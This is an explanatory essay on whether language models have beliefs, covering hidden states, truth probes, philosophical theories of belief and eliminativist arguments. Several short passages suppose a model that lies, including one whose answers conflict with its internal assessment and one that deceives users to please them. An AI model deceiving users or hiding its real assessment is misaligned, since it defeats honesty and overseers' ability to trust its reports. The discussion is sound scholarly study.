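# Do language models have beliefs? Embeddings, implicit knowledge and what models say

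## What a language model stores and what a belief is

Whether language models have beliefs is a question partly for the philosophy of mind and partly for interpretability research, which studies how such models work inside. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. To get from the text to the probabilities, the program computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers can sometimes recover facts from those numbers that the model's answer leaves out or contradicts. Some researchers describe this as finding out what the model believes. That description is contentious. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial systems risks treating them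 as human.

### One sentence through a model

Before a language model processes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If each word here is one token, the sentence has six. The model then looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a list of numbers, fixed since training, called the token's input embedding. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives example sizes of about 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary and about 768 numbers for each row, or about 38 million numbers in the table. The row for "Paris" is the same whether the text is about France, Paris Hilton or Paris, Texas.

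From here on, each of the six positions has its own list of numbers, which the model revises at every layer. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Six tokens therefore produce nearly 800,000 numbers across all the layers.

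A layer does two things, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The first is attention. At "France", say, the layer scores every position up to and including that one for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. The second is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each of its units responds to some pattern in the hidden state and, to the extent that it responds, contributes a fixed vector of its own. Both steps work by addition:

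new hidden state = old hidden state + what attention adds + what the feed-forward network adds

Information moves only from left to right, so in "Paris is the capital of France" the hidden state at "Paris" receives nothing from "France". The hidden states at the first five words are identical in that sentence and in "Paris is the capital of Italy", and any difference between the true sentence and the false one first appears inside the model at the last word. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, therefore look for a judgement about a statement's truth in the hidden state at its end.

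After the last layer, the readout turns the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. If the text so far is "Paris is the capital of", a good model gives "France" a high probability. To generate text, the program picks one of the probable tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

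A model's prediction forms gradually across its layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, followed this process in eight models from two families. Applying the readout directly to the early layers produced almost nothing intelligible, so they trained a small correction for each layer to convert its hidden states into a form suited to the readout. With that correction, the model's eventual top token already ranked first at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at about 35% by the end of roughly the first fifth of the model's depth. The long middle stretch of layers mostly narrows down the candidates, and roughly the last fifth converts the leading candidate into a form that suits the readout. A hidden state can therefore contain information that applying the readout directly at that layer would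 not reveal. However, the study tracked only the next token, and a model can be well on its way to predicting a word without anything inside it that amounts to a judgement about whether a sentence is true.

### Input embedding, hidden state, weights

Many papers call all these vectors embeddings. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), for example, uses the word for the vector at every stage, from the first lookup to the last layer. This is harmless for most engineering purposes, but it causes problems for questions about belief, because an input embedding is a much worse candidate for a belief than a hidden state is.

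The word "Paris" is not a claim, and neither is its vector, the row of numbers a model stores for it, even if that row lies close to the rows for "France" and "Rome". To illustrate the gap between concepts and claims, Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

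The hidden state at the end of the sentence is a better candidate. It can draw on every word, so it could encode the whole claim and perhaps also whether the claim is true, though nothing guarantees the latter. At "France", the model has to predict what follows, most likely a full stop or a comma, and no part of its output is reserved for truth or falsehood. But the difference between true and false is useful for predicting a lot of text (an encyclopedia article, a corrected exam), and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it a live hypothesis that models track the difference for that reason. If they do, the hidden state would hold the result only briefly, because that state is specific to this text and this run.

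The weights last longer than hidden states. They are all the numbers that training set, and they make up the input embedding table, the attention and feed-forward layers, and the readout. Running the model does not change them, so each new conversation starts with the same weights. If a model names Paris as the capital of France on Monday and again on Friday, in separate conversations with no hint in the prompt, the answer must come from the weights. In that respect, the weights are more like a person's memory than any hidden state is.

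*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) contrasts language models with an older kind of AI program, which stores entries such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and retrieves them to answer questions. A neural network's weights contain no such entries. The network uses a distributed representation, which generally spreads each fact across many weights that also help store other facts.

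A made-up network with four weights shows how this can work. The pair (1, 1) stands for France, (1, −1) for Italy, (2, 0) for Paris and (0, 2) for Rome. The network computes its first output number with the weights 1 and 1, and its second with the weights 1 and −1. Given France, it computes 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 and 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0, which is Paris. Given Italy, the same arithmetic yields 0 and 2, which is Rome. The network gets both capitals right, but no single weight stores the capital of France. Changing the −1 to 1 makes both answers wrong, because France then comes out as (2, 2) and Italy as (0, 0).

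### What a probe is

Hidden states are distributed in the same way, so looking at their numbers one at a time rarely helps. Researchers instead train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from hidden states alone. To build a probe for truth, they label many statements as true or false, run them through the model, save the hidden state at the end of each one, and adjust the probe until its output matches the labels.

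Suppose, as Herrmann and Levinstein do for illustration, that a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands. Four statements might come out like this (the values are invented):

| Statement | Hidden state | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | (5, 4) | 1 |
| Rome is the capital of France | (4, 5) | −1 |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | (1, 3) | −2 |

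Neither number alone separates the true statements from the false ones. The first number is 4 for a false statement and only 3 for a true one, while the second is 4 for a true statement and 3 for a false one. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a positive result for both true statements and a negative result for both false ones. A probe that does this subtraction has found a truth direction, a line through the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. The probe can then convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1, so that 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. If the hidden state for "Madrid is the capital of Spain" were (6, 3), the probe would output 0.95, even though that statement was not in its training data.

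The 0.95 may not measure the model's confidence, because the probe learned to separate two sets of statements that may differ in more than truth. Statements that are safe to label as true also tend to be easy to check online and widely accepted, and the probe could be detecting either of those. A difference in the hidden state also may not affect what the model does next. Chalmers distinguishes the information in a hidden state from the model's use of it, and notes that researchers can test for use by altering the hidden state and checking whether the output changes to match.

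### Belief

In the ordinary philosophical sense, to believe something is to take it to be true, which need not involve conviction or reflection. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People believe propositions, which declarative sentences express and which can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris ist die Hauptstadt Frankreichs" are different strings of tokens that express the same proposition.

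Belief is only one attitude that someone can take to a proposition. One person believes that Paris is the capital of France, another doubts it, and a novelist supposes for the length of a book that the capital is Lyon. So clearly encoding a proposition is not enough to make a hidden state a belief. To continue the novelist's story well, a model also needs some way of keeping track of the fact that Lyon is the capital in the story, but it would be odd to say that the model now believes Lyon is the capital of France.

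At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. A geographer believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief. When the thought comes to mind, for instance in answering a quiz question, the belief is occurrent. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, where occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, which include the hidden states, and dispositional attitudes would be in the weights.

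The match is helpful but loose. Something a user mentions in the prompt does not change the weights but can still shape every later reply in that conversation, so it lasts longer than a passing thought but not as long as a standing belief. People also have standing beliefs that the brain probably does not store separately. Someone who knows that there are eight planets presumably believes that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10 and so on. The lack of a separate entry in the weights therefore does not by itself rule out a standing belief.

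Belief also comes in degrees, called credences. A credence is a number between 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true), whereas a full belief is all or nothing. Philosophers often tie credence to betting. If you think it three times as likely that a restaurant is open as that it is closed, your credence that it is open is 0.75, and you should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. A person can have a high credence in a proposition without fully believing it. Many people think, for example, that the holder of one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 in losing and still not quite believe that the ticket will lose.

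The probabilities a language model outputs are probabilities of tokens, not credences. After "Paris is the capital of", some of the probability may go to "fashion" or "the", which lowers the share left for "France" for reasons unrelated to doubt about French geography. In a story about a confused tourist, the most probable next token may even make the sentence false. Betting is no easy way to measure a model's credences either, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model cannot collect its winnings and it is unclear that it would care about them.

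On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true and they are justified in believing it. Philosophers have amended this account many times, but most still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. Researchers who study language models use "know" much more loosely, often to mean little more than that a model reliably produces the right answer. Budding reports the objection that knowing what the capital of France is requires some concept of France and of a capital, and that an internal structure could cause a model to give the right answer without any such concept.

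Carrying information requires much less than having a belief. A tree's rings carry information about its age, since anyone can find it out by counting them, but the tree believes nothing about its age. Only the person counting them can be mistaken. In some marine bacteria, the information also steers behaviour. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske still denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thought belief requires a whole set of such indicators, working together and acquired partly through learning. He also thought that exactly how rich the set must be was largely a matter of terminology.

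A successful probe shows only that a hidden state carries information, as the tree rings do. Evidence that the model uses the information would make the state at least comparable to the bacteria's. What more a belief requires varies between theories. Earlier artificial systems, such as thermostats and chess computers, qualified only on theories that define belief almost entirely by behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that language models might qualify on a wider range of theories if their internal representations turn out to be complex enough.

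We still need to ask whether a hidden state at the end of a sentence, or some structure in the weights, is a belief. We also need to ask what it means when such a state and the output disagree. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is the capital of France" a score of 0.95, but the model answers "Lyon" when asked directly for the capital. If the hidden state is a belief, the model might be lying or playing along with a game that the prompt set up. If the state only carries information, the model isn't being insincere, and it is more likely that the information never reached the readout or that the probe was measuring something other than truth.

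## What theories of belief require of an inner state

Whether a hidden state can be a belief depends partly on whether beliefs are inner states at all, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. Some think that believing something means having a certain kind of representation in the head. Others think it depends on how a person acts and reacts, or on which beliefs best explain their behaviour, and that the inner mechanism matters less.

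### Three accounts of human belief

Ana believes that umbrellas help keep people dry, so she takes one on a wet morning. According to representationalism, she has an internal state that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry and functions as a belief. Together with her wish to stay dry, this state causes her to take the umbrella. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, thought of such states as sentences in an inner language, the language of thought. The same inner sentence could be a belief, a hope or a supposition, depending on its role in the rest of the mind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two of Fodor's requirements. A representation must have causal powers, and its effects must fit the patterns of everyday psychology. For instance, when Ana learns that it is raining, the state should help lead her to conclude that an umbrella would be useful.

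This makes examining a language model's internal states the obvious way to look for beliefs. Recovering the content of a hidden state with a probe isn't enough to show that it is a belief, because the state must also function as one. It need not resemble a sentence. Chalmers argues that a neural network could have beliefs without a language of thought or an architecture built around beliefs and desires.

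According to dispositionalism, Ana's belief is a pattern in what she does and would do. She takes an umbrella when it rains, recommends one to a visitor, and says yes if someone asks whether umbrellas work. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, the pattern also includes thoughts and feelings, such as the surprise she would feel if she got soaked under an undamaged umbrella. Something in her head has to produce this pattern, but the theory doesn't require it to be an inner sentence or to take any other particular form.

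People sometimes fit the pattern only in part, which Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. Chalmers suggests treating language models similarly when their answer to a question depends on the prompt. A model that recommends umbrellas to travellers, but agrees that they are useless as soon as a user says so, would neither clearly believe nor clearly fail to believe that umbrellas are useful. The feelings are a harder problem, since a model may have none. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, belief*, to avoid the question of consciousness.

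According to interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, Ana has whatever beliefs best explain her behaviour as that of a rational agent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe her desires as the goals that her actions promote, and her beliefs as the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them. If she takes an umbrella, she may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off. Her action would make equal sense if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain, so an interpreter has to work out her beliefs and desires together. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes from the start that the person is mostly right, at least about obvious matters such as whether it is raining.

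On this account, a language model has beliefs only if it also has something like desires. A model whose hidden states represented the world in detail would still have no beliefs if its behaviour were too disorganised to explain by goals. If beliefs and desires did explain its behaviour well, it would have beliefs even if nobody could match any of them to a hidden state.

Suppose again that a probe gives "Paris is the capital of France" a score of 0.95 and the model answers "Lyon". A representationalist can say that the model believes the capital is Paris but that this belief failed to affect the output. A dispositionalist would count the answer "Lyon" as evidence about what the model believes. If the model also planned trips to Lyon to visit the French government, and corrected users who named Paris as the capital, the dispositionalist would conclude that it does not believe the capital is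 Paris, despite the probe's score.

### Prediction and belief

Many sceptics think we can rule out beliefs in language models without examining their inner states. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a bare language model, without the chat interface, search tools or cameras that developers may add, doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He thought belief belongs to agents that can test claims against the world, as Ana can when she walks out into the rain and finds out whether her umbrella works. A bare model can't do this because it receives only text.

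Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the point about prediction confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet people track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model trained only to predict text might do so too. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the sceptic's inference the redescription fallacy. They add that chatbots undergo further training on other goals, so next-token prediction doesn't fully describe even what developers train them to do.

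A small case shows how predicting text can call for an estimate of something outside the text. A man sends one-word postcards from either Bergen or Seville, and at first the two are equally likely. In Bergen he writes "rain" 80% of the time and "sun" 20%, and in Seville the other way round. If the first card says "rain", the probability that he is in Bergen rises to 0.8. As long as he stays put, the probability that the next card says "rain" is then

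0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The natural way to get 0.68 is to work out where the man probably is, even though the task was only to predict a word. A program could instead memorise that "rain" is followed by "rain" 68% of the time, but with longer sequences and more cities it would soon have too much to memorise.

Shai and colleagues (2024) ran experiments of this kind, which Goldstein and Levinstein count among the best evidence that models represent the world. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from processes whose underlying condition never appears in the text. The transformers' hidden states came to encode how probable each underlying condition was, as well as information about the future beyond the next token. So training on prediction can produce something much like a credence. Whether training on human text produces credences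 about umbrellas or capitals is a separate empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it may not.

Shanahan objects that language models lack the contact with the world that belief requires. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain connects the animals to the model, though it is longer than in perception. Scientists also form hypotheses about things they cannot observe, and a capable enough model could do the same about whatever produced its text. Developers have since connected models to cameras, robot arms and software tools, so Shanahan's objection applies to fewer and fewer of the systems in use.

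The philosopher Grace Helton proposes a related requirement, that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights do not change after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still learn within a conversation. If told that the umbrella has a large hole, it may recommend the raincoat instead. The correction is gone in the next conversation, which they compare to human forgetting. The comparison is loose, because people keep some corrections and fixed weights keep none. Goldstein and Levinstein also conclude from Helton's requirement that a model might have occurrent beliefs, because its hidden states can change in response to evidence, without having any standing beliefs in its weights.

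### Truth as the standard of belief

Even a representation that tracks the world might not be a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that models represent the world, then ask what such a state is supposed to achieve. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining. If you aren't head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing defective about imagining that you are, but believing it is defective because it is false, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen.

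They apply this to a model that has only gone through pre-training, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. Its internal states are supposed to help assign the right probabilities to tokens. Suppose much of the text repeats the myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice. If a state that represents the myth as true helps with prediction, it is doing what it should, even though the myth is false. Likewise, nothing would be wrong with a simpler, inaccurate internal model of the world if it predicted the text better than an accurate one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that no state of a model with only pre-training is a belief.

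The reply to Shanahan doesn't answer this argument, because it concerned what a model in fact tracks, while Hofweber and colleagues are asking what the model's states are for. But the comparison with evolution raises a problem for their argument too. If truth isn't the standard for a state when it is only a means to good prediction, it is unclear why it should be the standard for human beliefs, since people's capacity for true belief evolved as a means to survival and reproduction.

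On teleosemantic theories of representation, a state can represent something even if doing so is only a means to another end. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states persisted because they helped toads catch flies. On these theories, that history gives the states the function of representing such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a similar way, by keeping what reduces prediction error. If some state reduced error because it tracked the truth, tracking the truth could be its function, even in a model that has only been pre-trained.

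Hofweber and colleagues think further training can supply the missing standard in any case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's states may acquire truth as one of their goals. Connecting the model to a camera could have the same effect, by making its states respond to what is in front of the camera. Training on text that developers chose for its truth could also have this effect, though not training on text that merely happened to be true.

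Human feedback gives a model this standard only imperfectly. Raters who accept the lightning myth will reward it, so the training favours what raters take to be true. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection, but it probably doesn't defeat their argument. A teacher who believes the myth will also reward a child for repeating it, and nobody concludes that the child's belief about lightning aims only at the teacher's approval. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers comes closer to rewarding truth, though over a narrow range of subjects.

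If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a probe cannot establish belief on its own. Two models could have identical hidden states after processing the sentence "Umbrellas help keep people dry", and only the one whose training rewarded truth would believe it.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to get credences from a model's answers. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, do the same for no, and leave out everything else:

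credence in p = probability of yes ÷ (probability of yes + probability of no)

If yes answers have a total probability of 0.6, no answers 0.2 and evasions the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the total for yes and no answers corrects for the probability that always goes to irrelevant words. The method fails, as its proponents say, for a model that has learned to lie, because it measures only the belief that the answers reveal.

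Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead. They want to find a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as probable to some degree, and that the model uses in working out what to write. They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One of their examples, about what to take out in the rain, can illustrate all of them. Suppose a researcher has trained a probe on statements about household objects, and it gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

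| Statement | Probe's score |
|---|---|
| Umbrellas help keep people dry | 0.94 |
| Umbrellas do not help keep people dry | 0.07 |
| An umbrella makes it easier to stay dry in the rain | 0.93 |
| Umbrellas help keep people dry, and spoons are made for cutting | 0.04 |
| 75 is bigger than 50 | 0.96 |
| 50 is bigger than 75 | 0.05 |

Accuracy requires the scores to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Umbrellas do keep people dry, so 0.94 is a good score. Accuracy matters because beliefs are supposed to explain success. If a model gives good advice about the weather, and its supposed beliefs about umbrellas are mostly false, something else must explain the advice. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and wrong. They chose truth because it is easier to test and does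 more to explain success.

Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes questions about free will, Keynesian economics and most future events. Even on settled questions, a probe may be detecting whether a statement is widely accepted rather than whether it is true. A probe can also score well on affirmative statements but fail on those containing "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann found with an earlier method.

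Coherence means that the scores should fit together. The credences for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and here 0.94 and 0.07 come close. A paraphrase should score about the same as the original, as the third statement does. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part, so the false claim about spoons should give the fourth statement a low score, and it does. If the scores didn't fit together in these ways, it would be hard to say what the model believes about umbrellas. Coherence can also be tested where nobody knows the truth. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

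Coherence isn't enough, because fiction can be coherent too. Everything in a carefully written novel where Lyon is the capital of France may fit together perfectly, and a probe that tracked what is true in the novel would pass a coherence test. It is also unclear whether a model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues observe that people learn from a world without contradictions, whereas a model learns from text full of them. A model whose only job is to match that text is not at fault for reproducing contradictions. They think the demand for coherence makes sense once training has given the model truth as an aim.

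Uniformity means that one method of decoding should work across subjects. The probe was trained on household objects, but it also sorts the two statements about numbers correctly. If "true" lay in one direction for umbrellas and in the opposite direction for numbers, the state would fail the condition, even though decoding could still work within each subject. Uniformity matters because researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers, so they need a method that carries over from subjects where they do.

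Uniformity is the easiest of the four conditions to dispute as a requirement on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model could track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, and they expect the notion of uniformity to change as decoding tools improve. Uniformity is also not enough by itself, since a direction that encoded sentence length might work equally well for sentences about umbrellas and sentences about arithmetic.

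Use means that the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. Suppose you tell a model that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. You then alter the hidden state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, pushing it towards false, and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, on the grounds that it gives some protection, that is evidence that the advice depended on the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model wasn't using, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

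If a model's use of an inner state were enough to make that state a belief, far too many states would count. For example, changing a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular makes it more likely to write "is" than "are", but a representation of grammatical number is not a belief. It is also hard to predict what a model will do with a belief without knowing the model's aims. True beliefs about umbrellas help both an honest adviser and a dishonest one, but the two give opposite advice.

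All four conditions come in degrees. People contradict themselves, get obvious things wrong and fail to act on what they believe, and we still find it useful to say they have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for models either. The better a state meets the four conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like. So a model's state about umbrellas could be more belief-like than its state about monetary policy, and there may be no exact point at which belief begins.

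They leave out any condition about time, although human beliefs mostly last from one day to the next. They do so because philosophers disagree about what rationality requires over time, and because researchers still lack good ways to track how a model's beliefs change.

### A log of everything a model believes and wants

The four conditions test for one kind of state. Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious project, propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire and supposition. The central challenge he sets is thought logging, which involves building a second system that reads the first one's internal workings and lists its attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that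 move, and then the move.

The idea has a precedent in the philosophy of human belief. In 1974 David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. This was a thought experiment, but researchers can record almost everything that happens inside a language model. Chalmers also uses a broad notion of an attitude that doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat has a goal and a representation of the temperature. A researcher can therefore log a system's attitudes without first deciding whether it has genuine beliefs.

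He names several obstacles. A system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete log of its beliefs would never end, and someone has to decide which ones are worth recording. No complete theory explains what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Many philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, in which case even perfect knowledge of the hidden states would not be enough to determine it.

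Existing tools each supply only part of a log. Probes need labelled examples, and mostly a new probe for each proposition, so they can't find a belief that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels and break a hidden state down into a few active features out of millions, but these features tend to be concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than claims about the bridge. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences but is often inaccurate about what led to the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a recent advance by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer free-form questions about it. This makes the search much more open-ended, though researchers still have to establish that the answers are right.

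Telling one attitude from another may be harder still. Chalmers notes that probes apply to belief-like states but do not obviously extend to goals.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes cannot separate belief from the mental states most similar to it. Their main example is acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. For example, Ana thinks it probably won't rain on Saturday, but she plans her garden party on the assumption that it will and orders a tent. If she called off the party, she would drop the assumption, but her opinion about the weather would stay the same.

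Acceptance could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, because it guides action, has to fit reasonably well with a person's other assumptions, occurs across many topics, and can often be accurate. Belief differs from acceptance in that it responds to evidence and does not change when only the practical stakes change. Telling the two apart therefore requires varying the evidence and the stakes and observing what the person does. Training a probe on sentences labelled true and false involves no such variation.

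Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find in models the concepts they bring to them. Probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether the labels described squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". They compare this to studying an ostrich feather in isolation and hoping to discover flight, drawing on a well-known argument in neuroscience. They recommend first studying what models do across many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, tools and amounts of earlier text, and using that to decide what to look for inside.

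Friedman and Duede's argument is effective against the probing experiments done so far, but it doesn't show that hidden states are the wrong place to look. A researcher could keep the evidence for rain fixed, make being caught without a tent worse, and see whether the probe's score for "It will rain on Saturday" changes. If it did, the state would look more like acceptance than belief. They say that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research task in itself, and they do not claim that inner methods are worthless. The condition of use already requires some behavioural evidence, since the model has to change its advice when the state changes. They add that one kind of prompt is not enough.

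Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for representation is already strong but the case for action is not. Part of their evidence for representation comes from the same Othello network. It learned only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could identify what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the hidden states to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein check findings like these against the main philosophical theories of representation and conclude that language models satisfy a key condition from each. However, later work suggests that the Othello network may predict moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

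They argue that a system also needs stable dispositions to act if it is to have beliefs and desires, and they leave open whether language models have them. They don't think producing only text is a barrier, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs. They give some weight to agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out long tasks with tools. When such an agent runs its code, finds an error and tries something else, it is natural to say that it wanted the code to work and believed it would. But a user sets the agent's goals, many agents keep no memory from one session to the next, and several layers of training and instructions may pull the agent's behaviour in different directions.

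They see instability as the most serious threat. A small change of wording can make a model behave quite differently, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of beliefs and goals. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. In that case, a model that tells one user that umbrellas work and another that they don't could have a stable belief about umbrellas and be lying to one of the users.

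These replies imply different things about the model's internal states. If the model is lying to please, its internal assessment of umbrellas should stay the same while its answers change. If each conversation produces an agent with beliefs of its own, the assessment may change along with the answers. A representationalist therefore has more evidence than an interpretationist, who has only the behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle on the representationalist view. Even so, they doubt that an internal state could count as a belief if it did not guide behaviour consistently across prompts.

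## Whether knowledge spread over many numbers can contain separate beliefs

If a network stores all its facts in the same weights, there may be no part of it that stores any one fact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that nothing in such a network could be a belief, and that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs either, a view philosophers call eliminativism. Their argument was about people, but it bears more directly on language models, because they are neural networks and it is disputed how closely the brain resembles one.

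### Separate beliefs as separate causes

Everyday psychology, the set of ideas we use to explain one another's behaviour, treats beliefs as separate items. In one example from Ramsey and colleagues, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. She may have gone today only because she wanted to see her assistant, although the e-mail would have been reason enough.

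The same goes for reasoning. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used.

Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption propositional modularity. Beliefs are separate states, each has a content, and each can cause something while the others stay idle. Their argument then runs as follows:

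1. If people have beliefs, those beliefs are separate states of this kind.
2. A network that spreads all its information over the same weights has no such states.
3. So if human memory is a network of that sort, people have no beliefs.

The conclusion needs a further assumption, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concludes that there were no planets. Chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, though they admit that no general test separates the two kinds of case and that the decision is a judgement call. They don't claim that human memory is such a network, and someone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat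 the argument as a reason to reject that theory of memory.

### Networks A and B

To show what they had in mind, they built a tiny network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encode an animal and the other eight encode a property, so "Dogs have fur" goes in as 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means true and an output near 0 means false. They trained the network on 16 propositions, until every true one scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1:

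| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The dashes mark combinations that were not in the training list. The network answered two of them correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", so it had not just memorised the list. The coding may have helped, because the strings for "legs" and "fleas" differ in only two digits and the network had already learned that cats have fleas.

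The network does all this with 68 weights and five biases (numbers added to a unit's total). Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer. The question does make sense for semantic networks, an older type of memory model in psychology, because each proposition has its own node and deleting that node removes only that proposition.

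They then trained Network B in the same way on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". Adding that fact to a semantic network would mean adding one node. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the fact about eggs.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on the same list usually end up with different weights if they start from different random values. Some of the differences between A and B may therefore have nothing to do with eggs. But this variation also supports another of their points. We treat people who believe that dogs have fur as having something psychological in common, but any number of networks could store that information, and we might find nothing they share by describing their weights.

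### Looking for the items at another level

Critics replied that the separate items might be there but hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden system of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought the critics needed to show that such a system was likely.

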